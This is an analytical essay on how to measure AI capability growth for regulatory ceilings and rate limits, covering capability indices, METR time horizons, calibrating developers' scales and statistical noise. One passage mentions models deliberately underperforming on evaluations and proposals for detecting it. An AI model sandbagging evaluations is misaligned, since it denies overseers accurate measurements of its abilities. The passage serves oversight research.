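Epoch AI and Anthropic fit all models and benchmarks together and repeat the whole fit when they add data, so a new model's results can change an old model's score. In the example with P and Q, if the hard benchmark has a difficulty of 120, P's score of 27 percent on it implies a capability of 110. If later results suggest that the difficulty is 118, the same score implies a capability of 108. The easy benchmark still implies 110, so the new fit will put P between 108 and 110, although nobody has tested P again.

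Anthropic reports that such shifts stay well within its error bars, but they still matter for enforcement. A refit could move a model's score from just under a ceiling to above it, with no change to the model. Under a rate limit, an inspector should take both scores from the same refit. Subtracting last year's published score from this year's would count the shift as growth, and such shifts may add up over many years.

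### Time horizons

METR's time horizon avoids arbitrary anchors by measuring difficulty in human working time. If p is a model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the original method of Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, assumes

ln(p / (1 − p)) = u − v log₂ t,

where u reflects the model's capability and v how quickly its chances fall as tasks get longer. Setting p to one half gives a time horizon of 2^(u/v) minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe this as item response theory with human time in place of an estimated difficulty. GPT-4's time horizon is about 4 minutes.

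Minutes are a natural unit but hard to measure. METR's 2026 version has 228 tasks, mostly from software engineering, and typically about four engineers attempted each one. METR averaged the times of those who succeeded. For 29 percent of the tasks, it had too few valid results and used an expert's estimate instead. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every time horizon is wrong by that factor too, but the doubling time doesn't change.

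The strongest evidence so far that growth is easier to measure than level comes from a reanalysis of METR's data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation.

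ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers. If it did, the measured times for long tasks would be too short, and the error would grow as models reached those tasks, which would distort the doubling time as well.

When METR changed its tasks and testing software in January 2026, it did not retest the models from before 2023. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) combines the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 with the new series and reports the same doubling time as before, 196 days. That is reassuring, though some of the agreement comes from the two trends sharing their earliest points.

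### Running out of long tasks

Time horizon estimates also become less precise for the most capable models. In early 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the model had nearly exhausted METR's tests. METR had few very long tasks, and more of the human completion times for those tasks were guesses.

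Longer tasks cost more to make. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that paying two specialists to attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing them.

By November 2026, METR had added longer tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the best models would complete half of a set of 32-hour tasks within about a month, and a year later their time horizon would be more than 250 hours. The million-dollar set would give precise measurements for only part of that year.

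METR's report also covers work that software can't easily grade. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks with checkable answers are the easiest to train models on and the easiest to put in a benchmark, so an index made of such tasks may grow faster than capability as a whole.

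### Whether equal steps are equal gains

Under a rate limit of 13 ECI points a year, a rise from 110 to 123 counts the same as one from 150 to 163. A ceiling on the score instead assumes that models with the same score have about the same abilities and are about equally dangerous.

Epoch AI calls the ECI linear, meaning a 10-point gain should, in theory, be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. In the formula, equal gains in x multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by equal factors. With a steepness of 0.1, for example, ten more points always multiply the odds by 2.7. But this regularity comes from the choice of a logistic curve, and someone could stretch the top of the scale, reshape the curves to match, and predict the same scores. The data can show that one model is more capable than another, but the size of the gap between them depends partly on the curve shape the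 designers assumed.

Epoch AI also warns that other things people care about may not be linear in ECI. When it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so a steady rise in ECI would mean exponential growth in task length. Ho and colleagues found a fairly close fit between their capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon (an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit).

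Doublings of the time horizon aren't equal steps either. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve that all models share, which better predicted results left out of the fit. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the aim was to limit capability, a rate limit set in doublings would have been much too strict between 2 and 30 minutes.

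A single number can also hide uneven progress. Ho and colleagues' method underestimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on a coding benchmark and the scores of Google's Gemini models on a benchmark that involves images. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four skills for each model instead of one overall capability, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for humans but hard for AI. A 5-point rise in a single combined score could come from small gains in every skill or a large gain in one dangerous skill.

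Models with equal scores can also differ in the quality of their work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research, and none met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. Fable 5.2 and Astra are roughly level at the top of the ECI, so a ceiling on the ECI would apply about equally to both. But Astra averaged 65 percent on the research tasks, 17 points less than Fable 5.2.

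*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared time horizons inferred from the ECI with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is expected because the companies' everyday tasks are messier than METR's, but the gap isn't constant. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. If the index overstated growth in the same way, a rate limit based on it would have counted progress that did not show up in OpenAI's research.

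## Putting different developers on one scale

A developer can place all its own models on one combined benchmark scale, but a second developer that does the same with other tests will end up with a different scale. Write x for a developer's true capability on some reference scale and y for the score it gets from its own tests. If a straight line relates the two scales,

y(t) = a + u × x(t) + e(t),

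where a is the offset between the scales, u is the number of the developer's points that make up one reference point, and e is noise. A regulator who wants to hold several developers to one ceiling has to know a and u for each of them. To measure one developer's growth, the regulator subtracts last year's score:

y(t) − y(t−1) = u × (x(t) − x(t−1)) + e(t) − e(t−1).

A growth rate doesn't depend on the scale's offset, but it does depend on the unit. A ratio of two growth rates doesn't depend on the unit either, because the unit multiplies both the recent rate and the earlier one. Anthropic's acceleration threshold relies on such a ratio. As Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), it compares the company's pace only with its own past pace. Anthropic could therefore find that it had doubled its speed without knowing anything about Google's models.

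### A five-point offset

Alder and Birch are two imaginary developers whose best models are equally capable, at 150 on the reference scale. Both improve by 15.5 points a year, slightly more than the 13 points that Ho and colleagues' data imply. Alder's scale is accurate, and Birch's reads 5 points high.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| True capability this year | 150 | 150 |
| Score on its own scale | 150 | 155 |
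| Common ceiling of 152 | complies | appears to violate |
| Score a year later, if neither stops | 165.5 | 170.5 |
| Measured growth | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Limit of 16 points a year | complies | complies |

Alder will reach the ceiling in about a month and a half. Birch appeared to reach it more than two months ago, when its true capability was 147. The ceiling therefore affects two equal developers about four months apart (5 ÷ 15.5 ≈ 0.32 years), while the rate limit affects them equally.

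An error of five ECI points is large at the frontier. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models in their data, including models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other, or just under five ECI points. An offset like Birch's could therefore make the weakest of the ten score as high as the strongest.

### Why developers' scales differ

The most obvious reason developers are hard to put on one scale is that they use different tests and keep many of them private. Anterola and colleagues complain that this makes it hard for outsiders to check whether a company has crossed its own threshold. The mix of tests also matters because developers have different strengths. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares the general ECI with versions built only from software or mathematics benchmarks.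 Most generations of Claude models score higher on the software version than on the general index. An index weighted towards coding would therefore favour Anthropic, and one weighted towards mathematics would lower its models' scores relative to those of other developers.

Even the same test can give different results when the software around it changes. In 2026, Anthropic updated its version of a virology test so that newer models could use their reasoning settings. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version and 0.59 on the new one. The two models switched places, though Anthropic considers the differences too small to matter.

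The software varies more between companies. Ho and colleagues note that Epoch AI uses a consistent setup for its own test runs, but the scores it collects from elsewhere were generally not produced with the same agent software (the program that lets a model use tools and work in steps). Developers also reuse each other's published scores. In its benchmark tables for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic took competitors' scores from the competitors' publications and did not rerun the tests (Digital Applied, 2026).

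Models score higher when they can use more computing to answer. For its index, Anthropic takes each model's best result across its thinking and effort settings, so if a competitor reported results at default settings, its model would look weaker than it is. Choosing one fair limit on computing is difficult because extra computing raises some models' scores more than others. In July 2026, METR published a survey by Tom Cunningham of ways to compare AI agents when this is the case.

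Some testers are also better than others at getting a model to show what it can do. While testing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of context even when they could handle a million, and had to retest an older model. Outside testers can be at a greater disadvantage. One group tested an early version of Mythos Preview on an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five key insights. But the testers had so little time that Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the results as a lower bound.

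Safeguards widen the gap between what developers and outside testers can measure. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, 20.9 percent of Fable's attempts triggered a safety refusal, after which an older model took over. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* concludes that outsiders can't measure the model's capabilities directly, because Anthropic may retune the safeguards at any time, and a score without them would describe a version the public can't use. A ceiling meant to keep dangerous capabilities from existing at all would have to apply to the version without safeguards, which outsiders can test only if the developer lets them.

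If the ceiling is on compute, two developers with identical training runs may report different totals. The European Commission's 30 percent tolerance would let those totals differ by a factor of nearly 1.9, or 0.27 OOMs. Developers can also arrange the work differently. The AI Futures Project worries that a company might sell computing time to an outside firm, have it generate training data, and buy the data back, in which case the compute behind that data would be counted as the outside firm's.

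Finally, developers and outsiders may attach different dates to the same model. Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published its system card on 7 April, 42 days later. At 15.5 points a year, the choice of date makes a difference of 1.8 points. Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners and never released it generally, so a rule based on release dates might have missed it altogether.

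### How Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's

The best-documented mismatch is between Anthropic's index (AECI) and Epoch AI's (ECI), which use the same method. Anthropic fitted AECI to its internal results and Epoch AI's public scores together to put both on one scale. But few tests and models appear in both sets, so Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with public ECI scores, and it gave its index a separate name to avoid confusion.

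Having few overlaps is a problem because they are the only link between the two groups. Claude models that took the same internal tests may be placed correctly relative to each other, and so may the other developers' models, while the distance between the two groups is wrong. For example, if Anthropic ran several competitors' models on its internal tests with software designed for Claude, and this lowered their scores, the estimated difficulty of those tests would be too high. Every Claude model that did well on them would then move up relative to the competition. It is unknown whether anything like this happened, but adding more Claude results would not correct it.

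The public ECI and Anthropic's AECI both set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130, which aligns the two scales only at that point. If an AECI point were 10 percent smaller than an ECI point, the gap between a model's two scores would grow with its distance from 130. A model at 162 on ECI, 32 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, would score about 165.6 on AECI (32 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 35.6).

### How calibration could work

Developers could run the same two anchor models through their private tests. Suppose Alder's tests put the anchors at 130 and 150, and Birch's put them at 133 and 155. Birch's 22 points cover the same distance as Alder's 20, so u is 1.1. Subtracting 133 from a Birch score, dividing by 1.1 and adding 130 converts it to Alder's scale, so a score of 166 becomes 160.

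The anchors have to be close in capability to the models that matter. Suppose the two scales were identical, but Birch's tests mistakenly rated the upper anchor 151 instead of 150. The conversion would then turn a score of 162 into about 160.5, so a 1-point error at the anchor would grow to about 1.5 points at the frontier. Anchors also have to stay the same, so models with downloadable weights work better, because everyone can keep an identical copy. A model that developers can reach only over the internet may change without notice.

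A developer under a ceiling would have a reason to cheat on this procedure. The higher the scores Birch gets from the anchors, the more the conversion subtracts from its own models' scores, so it could put more effort into getting good results from the anchors than from its own model. Requiring the same software and budget for both would help, but no rule can ensure that Birch tests both with equal skill.

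Sealed tests, which no developer sees in advance, would limit such tricks. The AI Futures Project recommends including some private benchmarks in any index the government uses, to make it harder to game. Developers could keep their own tests, and if they all ran their newest models on a shared sealed set, it could link their private scales with far fewer questions than a full index needs. The questions would have to cover the same range of skills as the full index, because a set of only coding problems would measure the offset in coding, which may differ from the offset in mathematics, as the Claude results show.

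The third option is for one outside evaluator to test every developer's models. METR already works with several companies. Its *november 2025 progress report* (2025) describes an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release and a review of Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk. It also sets out a plan to assess each company regularly and combine the results into industry-wide assessments. METR and Epoch AI both tested Mythos Preview before its release, and Anthropic used their findings in its own risk assessment. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2 again included a section on METR's findings.

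METR's closest look so far took eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute and AI use. That is about half a person-year, so doing the same at five developers would take fewer than three people for a year. Staffing is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle.

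Access is probably an obstacle to putting different developers on one scale. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to unreleased models. An evaluator that calibrated several competitors would hold secrets from all of them. It could publish each developer's a and u without revealing much, but the public would have to take those two numbers on trust.

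An outside evaluator may also read a developer's data differently. METR saw the private version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and agreed, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that catastrophic risk was low. But Anthropic had concluded that the mid-July models had not crossed its early warning threshold, and METR thought they plausibly might have.

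The AI Futures Project suggests two ways to stop developers from making their models underperform on purpose. One is to train the models further on the tested tasks, which should bring out hidden ability. The other is to have AI auditors search development records for signs of deliberate underperformance. Both would require much more access than an outside evaluator needs to run a benchmark.

### What does not cancel

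A developer's growth is easy to measure only if its unit matches the regulator's and its testing stays the same. With the unit of 1.1 from the anchor example, Birch's true growth of 15.5 points is measured as 17.05 points, which breaks a limit of 16. Alder grew by the same amount and complies. To comply, Birch would have to keep its true growth below about 14.5 points.

Better testing causes a similar error. If Birch discovers that its testing software lowered last year's model's score by 3 points, and fixes the problem before testing this year's model, its measured growth will be 18.5 instead of 15.5. A developer can correct this by retesting the old model with the new software, as Anthropic did after finding its context bug, but only if it notices what has changed.

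Sometimes the set of tests changes. Anthropic used 11 evaluations to score Claude Opus 4.8, compared with 25 for earlier launches. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* infers that Anthropic also recalculated the older scores on the smaller set, since all of them moved slightly. If so, Anthropic compared its own models on the same tests, but the scores it published at earlier launches are based on a different set.

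A developer's strengths can also change. Epoch AI found that the mathematics scores of the last two Claude Opus models in its comparison, 4.6 and 4.7, were within 1 point of their general ECI, and that earlier models had larger gaps. An index with many mathematics tests would show this catching up as extra growth, and one with many coding tests would not show it.

METR's estimate of acceleration on Anthropic's index depended on whether it included one developer's models or all developers' models. METR found that Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but the figure was 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case some of its apparent acceleration is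 a correction of old measurements. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are, in which case the pooled figure would be the misleading one. The first would be the kind of error that is supposed to cancel when a developer is compared with itself.

### When a rate limit needs a common scale

A drawback of limiting each developer's own growth is that it preserves the ranking. If every developer grows at the maximum rate, one that starts 10 points behind stays 10 points behind. Regulators may prefer to limit the growth of the industry's frontier, the highest score of any developer, and let the others catch up. To do that, they have to know which developer has the highest score.

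Suppose Alder leads this year at 150, and next year Birch takes the lead with a true capability of 160. Birch's scale reads 5 points high, so its score is 165, and the frontier appears to have risen by 15 points instead of 10. If Alder regains the lead a year later at 170, the frontier appears to have risen by only 5. The offset cancels when each developer's growth is measured separately, but it distorts the frontier's measured growth whenever the lead changes hands.

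A limit on growth subtracts a developer's earlier score from its new one, but a new developer has no earlier score. A regulator could exempt a new developer's first model, but the developer could then start far above everyone else, and an established developer could avoid its own limit by setting up a new company. Alternatively, the regulator could let new developers start no higher than the current frontier. This is a limit on level, so it requires scoring new developers on the same scale as the leaders.

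When two developers merge, they must choose whose past scores to keep. If Alder and Birch merged while both were truly at 150, they could keep Birch's score of 155 as their starting point and test the next model with Alder's software. Their measured growth would then be 5 points too low, whereas starting from Alder's score and testing with Birch's software would make it 5 points too high.

The same thing happens when a developer's evaluator changes. Birch's new evaluator may score its model 5 points lower than the old one did, and the regulator can't tell from the two scores whether the difference comes from the model or the testing. To separate the two effects, both evaluators would have to test at least two of the same models before the handover.

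## Error in one reading of the rate of change

Noise remains even when a developer keeps the same unit, tests and software. It distorts a measurement of growth more than one of level, because growth over a few months is small. Over three months, the error in the measured growth of Anthropic's index (AECI) may be as large as the growth itself.

### When a difference is more accurate than a level

As before, a reading is y = x + b + e, where x is the true capability, b is the bias and e is the noise. Let σ be the standard deviation, or typical size, of the noise, and let ρ be the correlation between the noise in two readings. The noise in the two readings is unrelated if ρ is 0 and identical if ρ is 1.

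One reading misses the true level by b + e, so its mean squared error is b² + σ². The difference between two readings misses the true growth by e₂ − e₁. The bias has dropped out, and the mean squared error is

σ² + σ² − 2ρσ² = 2σ²(1 − ρ).

The difference is more accurate than a single reading when this is less than b² + σ², which simplifies to

b² > σ²(1 − 2ρ).

If the errors are uncorrelated, subtracting helps only when the bias is larger than σ. If their correlation ρ is above one half, subtracting helps even when there is no bias.

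Anthropic's interval for Claude Mythos 5.1, from 158.20 to 169.00, gives a rough value for σ. A 95 percent interval spans about 3.9 standard deviations if the errors are normally distributed, so σ is about 2.75 points. If the errors are also unrelated, a five-point bias like Birch's would favour measuring growth over measuring level, but a two-point bias would not.

Both cases occurred in one of Anthropic's own tests, which measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. In June 2026, Anthropic found that its earlier runs had used whichever processor was available, and it repeated them on a fixed one. The scores of Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview rose by 46 and 43 percent. Because the two errors were nearly equal, the measured improvement from Opus 4.7 to Mythos Preview hardly changed, from 1.22× to 1.20×. But the score of Claude Opus 4.6 rose by only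 2 percent, so the improvement from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview went from 1.41× to 1.98×. An auditor who compared the published scores of those two models would have missed more than half of the gain.

An error of a given size also matters more under a rate limit. If the best models gain 15.5 points a year, a 2.75-point error in a level would make a ceiling apply about two months early or late. If the errors in two readings are unrelated, the difference between the readings has a standard error of 2.75 × √2, or 3.9 points, which is about as much growth as a limit of 15.5 points a year allows between checks three months apart.

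### How long a doubling takes to show

To turn a difference into a yearly rate, an auditor divides it by the time between the readings, T, and the error is divided by T as well:

standard error of the yearly rate = σ√(2(1 − ρ)) / T.

If the errors are unrelated and the readings are a quarter of a year apart, the standard error is 3.9 × 4, or about 15.6 points a year. The trend the auditor is trying to measure is 15.5 points a year. A developer that grew exactly on trend would have about a one in six chance of appearing to have doubled its pace, and the same chance of appearing to have made no progress.

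Waiting helps because the extra growth accumulates while the noise stays about the same size. A developer that doubles its pace pulls ahead of the old trend by 15.5 points a year. This excess reaches two standard errors, or 7.8 points, after about six months, but noise would still push the measured excess below that threshold about half the time. For the auditor to catch a doubling five times out of six, the excess has to reach three standard errors, which takes about nine months.

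Testing more models between the first and last reduces the error in the slope only slightly. A third model released exactly halfway between two others adds nothing to the precision of the fitted slope, because its score affects just the height of the line. Five evenly spaced models reduce the error by about a tenth compared with two models spanning the same period.

### How shared benchmarks help

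Two models that take the same tests share much of the error that comes from the choice of benchmarks, so ρ will be high. With σ at 2.75 points and the old trend at 15.5 points a year, the effect is large:

| Correlation (ρ) | Standard error of the difference | Yearly rate, measured over 3 months | Time until a doubling reaches 2 standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 points | ±15.6 | 6 months |
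| 0.5 | 2.75 points | ±11.0 | 4.3 months |
| 0.8 | 1.7 points | ±7.0 | 2.7 months |
| 0.9 | 1.2 points | ±4.9 | 1.9 months |

Anthropic doesn't publish ρ, but two of its system cards provide weak evidence about it. In July 2026, Anthropic put Claude Opus 5 at 162.1 and Claude Mythos 5 at 161.3. By September, after it had added more data and refitted the index, the scores were 160.73 and 159.46. They had fallen by 1.4 and 1.8 points, but the gap between them had changed by only about half a point. A high correlation would produce this pattern, but two models are far too few to estimate ρ.

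The benefit disappears if the auditor mixes refits. Mythos 5.1 was 1.25 points ahead of Opus 5 when both were scored in the same refit. But its September score of 161.98 was slightly lower than the 162.1 that Anthropic had published for Opus 5 in July, so comparing those two scores would suggest that Anthropic had made no progress.

Evaluators keep replacing outgrown benchmarks, so readings further apart in time share fewer tests. A longer wait therefore reduces the error in the yearly rate but also lowers ρ. Given the earlier argument about overlapping refits, the published intervals may understate the error from benchmark choice by half. If they do, σ is about 5.5 and every time in the last column doubles.

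### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic made the first public attempt to measure acceleration in this way in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It took the best-scoring configuration of each of its models and dropped the models that had not set a new high. It then split the remaining points at a date, fitted a straight line to each part, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It did this three times, splitting at the release date of each of the three models before Mythos Preview.

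The slope ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the date chosen for the break. With the break at Opus 4.5, Anthropic's pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

The two figures are so far apart because the later line covers so little time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 only 61 days before it announced Mythos Preview, so the line with its break at Opus 4.6 rests almost entirely on those two models. By the formula above, if errors are unrelated, a slope over 61 days has a standard error of about 23 points a year, or 1.5 on the ratio. Two standard errors on either side of 4.3 give a range of about 1.3 to 7.3. With the break at Opus 4.5, the later line covers 134 days, and the range around 1.86 is about 0.5 to 3.2, which includes 1, meaning no acceleration. Shared benchmarks would narrow both ranges by an unknown amount.

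Anthropic checked its result by removing groups of benchmarks and groups of models, and reports that the ratio was relatively stable. It also ran a walk-forward analysis, refitting the whole index for each past release date using only the data available then, to test whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. Anthropic describes this analysis but doesn't give its result.

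It did conclude that its capabilities had bent upwards. Its threshold, though, also depends on whether AI caused the change, and Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled its pace:

- It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify, and they had made the advances without significant help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and the hardest to back up in public, because the details are sensitive.
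- The slope reflects work done before Mythos Preview existed, so any help from AI would have come from earlier models.
- Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but research also needs compute to test ideas. Anthropic estimated that the overall gain in pace was below 2×, and that reaching 2× would take roughly ten times as much added productivity.
- In the first weeks of use, staff credited the model with several major research contributions, which turned out on inspection to be smaller than they had first seemed.

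METR later suspected that the staff had overestimated the productivity figure, which would strengthen Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic was still less confident in that conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

None of these reasons would matter under a rate limit with a fixed allowance, where growth counts the same whether people or AI produced it. Anterola and colleagues see this as an advantage. They think a threshold based on rate makes sense even when the cause is uncertain, because faster progress gives defenders less time to prepare whatever its cause.

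### A jump or a new slope

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. The Opus 4.7 system card placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a trend line that rose 13.6 points a year, a gap equal to about five months of progress. A single point above the line could mean that Anthropic made a one-time jump and then returned to its old pace, or that it started to improve faster. Only scores from later models can distinguish the two, because the distance from the old line would stay the same after a jump but keep growing after a change of slope.

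In June, Mythos 5 scored 161.29, compared with 158.91 for the best version of Mythos Preview in the same refit. The gain of 2.4 points in two months was close to the old pace, and Anthropic concluded that the Mythos Preview jump had "simply shifted up" the trend. It was too early to conclude this. At twice the old pace, the gain would have been about 5.2 points, and the difference between 2.4 and 5.2 is less than one standard error if the errors are unrelated.

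In July, Opus 5 became the first Opus model to score above the old trend, a small sign of faster growth, though Anthropic called the picture "not conclusive". In September, Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 points more than Mythos 5, and Anthropic interpreted the jump of Mythos Preview as a "one-time event". It had better evidence for this by then, because that gain and the previous one add up to about 4.9 points in five months, while a doubled pace would have produced about 13, a difference of roughly two standard errors.

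Released models may not show the whole trend. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that an internal model, which Anthropic described in August as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, was only 1.5 points ahead on AECI, about a month of progress, but did much better on a test of replacing Anthropic's researchers. He suspects that the index understates the model because Anthropic did not give it a broad range of general skills. Anthropic also warned in September that its internal indicators lag, so it would have trouble measuring very recent acceleration.

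METR's assessment in November reached a different conclusion. Bot Mutiny reports that it found a ratio of 1.9, with the break at October 2025 and a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different choices in the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The 95 percent interval is narrower than any Anthropic could have calculated in April because METR had a year of data after the break instead of two to four months. If the errors are unrelated, the formula gives a standard error of 0.25 on the ratio for a one-year window. An interval of two standard errors either way would be about 1.0 wide, which is not far from METR's 1.3.

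A one-time jump inside METR's window would also have raised its ratio. Adding 5.8 points to a year in which Anthropic otherwise gained 13.6 points gives a ratio of about 1.4, so the Mythos Preview jump could explain part of METR's 1.9 but probably not all of it. According to Lorica, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though less of the speed-up in late 2025.

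After weighing this and other evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, repeats the range and considers the doubling obvious. Shorter accounts can easily omit the range, as does the summary at the top of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), which gives only "around twice as quickly".

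The range matters because Anthropic's threshold is exactly two. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. No measurement described here could separate 1.97 from 2, so Anthropic had to use judgement to decide which side of the threshold it was on.

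Google DeepMind's policy describes its threshold as "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates" and gives no number. In October 2026, according to Decrypt, the company reported that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, even though AI wrote most of its production code. Its model Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and investment in its organisation. If the index is about as noisy as Anthropic's, the steady rise is fair evidence against a doubling of the growth rate that began a year earlier, and weak evidence against one that began that summer.

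### Five times a fixed baseline

The threshold that Anterola and colleagues proposed in July 2026 is much less sensitive to noise. They define the rate of improvement of a company's newest frontier model as

r = (C₂ − C₁) / (t₂ − t₁),

where C₂ and C₁ are the capability scores of that model and an earlier one, and t₂ and t₁ are their release dates. The company crosses the threshold if r is at least five times the baseline rate, r₀, and the two dates are at least three months apart. If a company releases models more often than that, the calculation goes back to the most recent frontier model that is at least three months older.

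The number five comes from OpenAI's policy, and the three months are an interpretation of its phrase "several months". Anterola and colleagues argue that five times the normal pace for three months can be equivalent to Anthropic's doubling if both are counted as extra progress. The first produces 15 months of progress in three, and twice the normal pace for a year produces 24 months in 12, so the extra is a year of progress in both cases. At 15.5 points a year, that is four standard errors even if the errors are unrelated.

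The two rules detect the same amount of extra progress over different periods, so they respond differently to a moderate speed-up. A company growing on trend would almost never cross the fivefold line by accident. But a company that tripled its pace for years would gain two extra years of progress every year without ever crossing the line. Anterola and colleagues present the threshold as a minimum that every company should be willing to accept, and companies may set stricter ones.

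They tested it on Mythos Preview with scores read off Anthropic's chart. Opus 4.6 was less than three months older, so they went back to Opus 4.5:

(161 − 145) / 134 days × 365 ≈ 43.6 points a year.

The baseline was the slope between two older models, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about 16.4 points a year. The ratio of the newer slope to this baseline was 2.66. Ignoring the three-month rule and using Opus 4.6 instead gave a newer slope of 53.9 points a year and a ratio of 3.29. Both ratios are below five.

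The three-month rule is useful here because noise alone can more easily push a company over the limit when the gap between two models is shorter. With unrelated errors of 2.75 points in each score, the first ratio has a standard error of about 0.65, so five is more than three standard errors away. The second ratio has a standard error of 1.4, so five is only slightly more than one standard error away.

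The ratio also depends on which release dates are used. Anterola and colleagues would prefer the date when a model became available inside the company, but companies don't always publish it. Using the internal release date for Mythos Preview, six weeks before the system card, but the public date for Opus 4.5 raises the ratio from 2.66 to about 3.9. A fair comparison would need internal dates for both models. A company could also delay a release to lengthen the interval and lower its measured rate, so Anterola and colleagues suggest that external audits may be needed.

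### The choice of baseline

Anterola and colleagues consider fitting the baseline to 2018 to 2024 or to 2024 alone. The longer period allows a more precise fit, but if progress sped up during those years, fitting to 2024 alone gives a higher baseline and a more lenient threshold. Their worked example uses only two models, 357 days apart. If each score were as uncertain as that of Mythos 5.1, the baseline of 16.4 would have a standard error of about 4.

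The baselines for Anthropic's index differ by less than that, but still enough to change a verdict:

| Baseline | Points a year | Double the trend | Five times the trend | Ratio for a later slope of 28.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's line through eight models up to Opus 4.6 | 13.6 | 27.2 | 68.0 | 2.1 |
| Anthropic's earlier line with the break at Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 31.0 | 77.5 | 1.9 |
| Anterola and colleagues' two models | 16.4 | 32.7 | 81.8 | 1.8 |

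Anthropic's lowest slope ratio gives a pace of 28.8 points a year, which is more than double the first baseline but less than double the other two. Writing one number into the rule would settle which baseline applies, even if that number is slightly wrong. If the baseline instead moved with each new measurement, errors could build up from one period to the next.

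## How errors add up over successive periods

A common objection to rate limits is that their errors add up. Under a level limit, an inspector compares each new model with the same ceiling, but a rate limit requires a new growth measurement every period, and each measurement adds its own error. After a few years, a developer could be far above the level legislators intended without ever appearing to break the limit. Whether this happens depends largely on which score the inspector uses as the start of each period.

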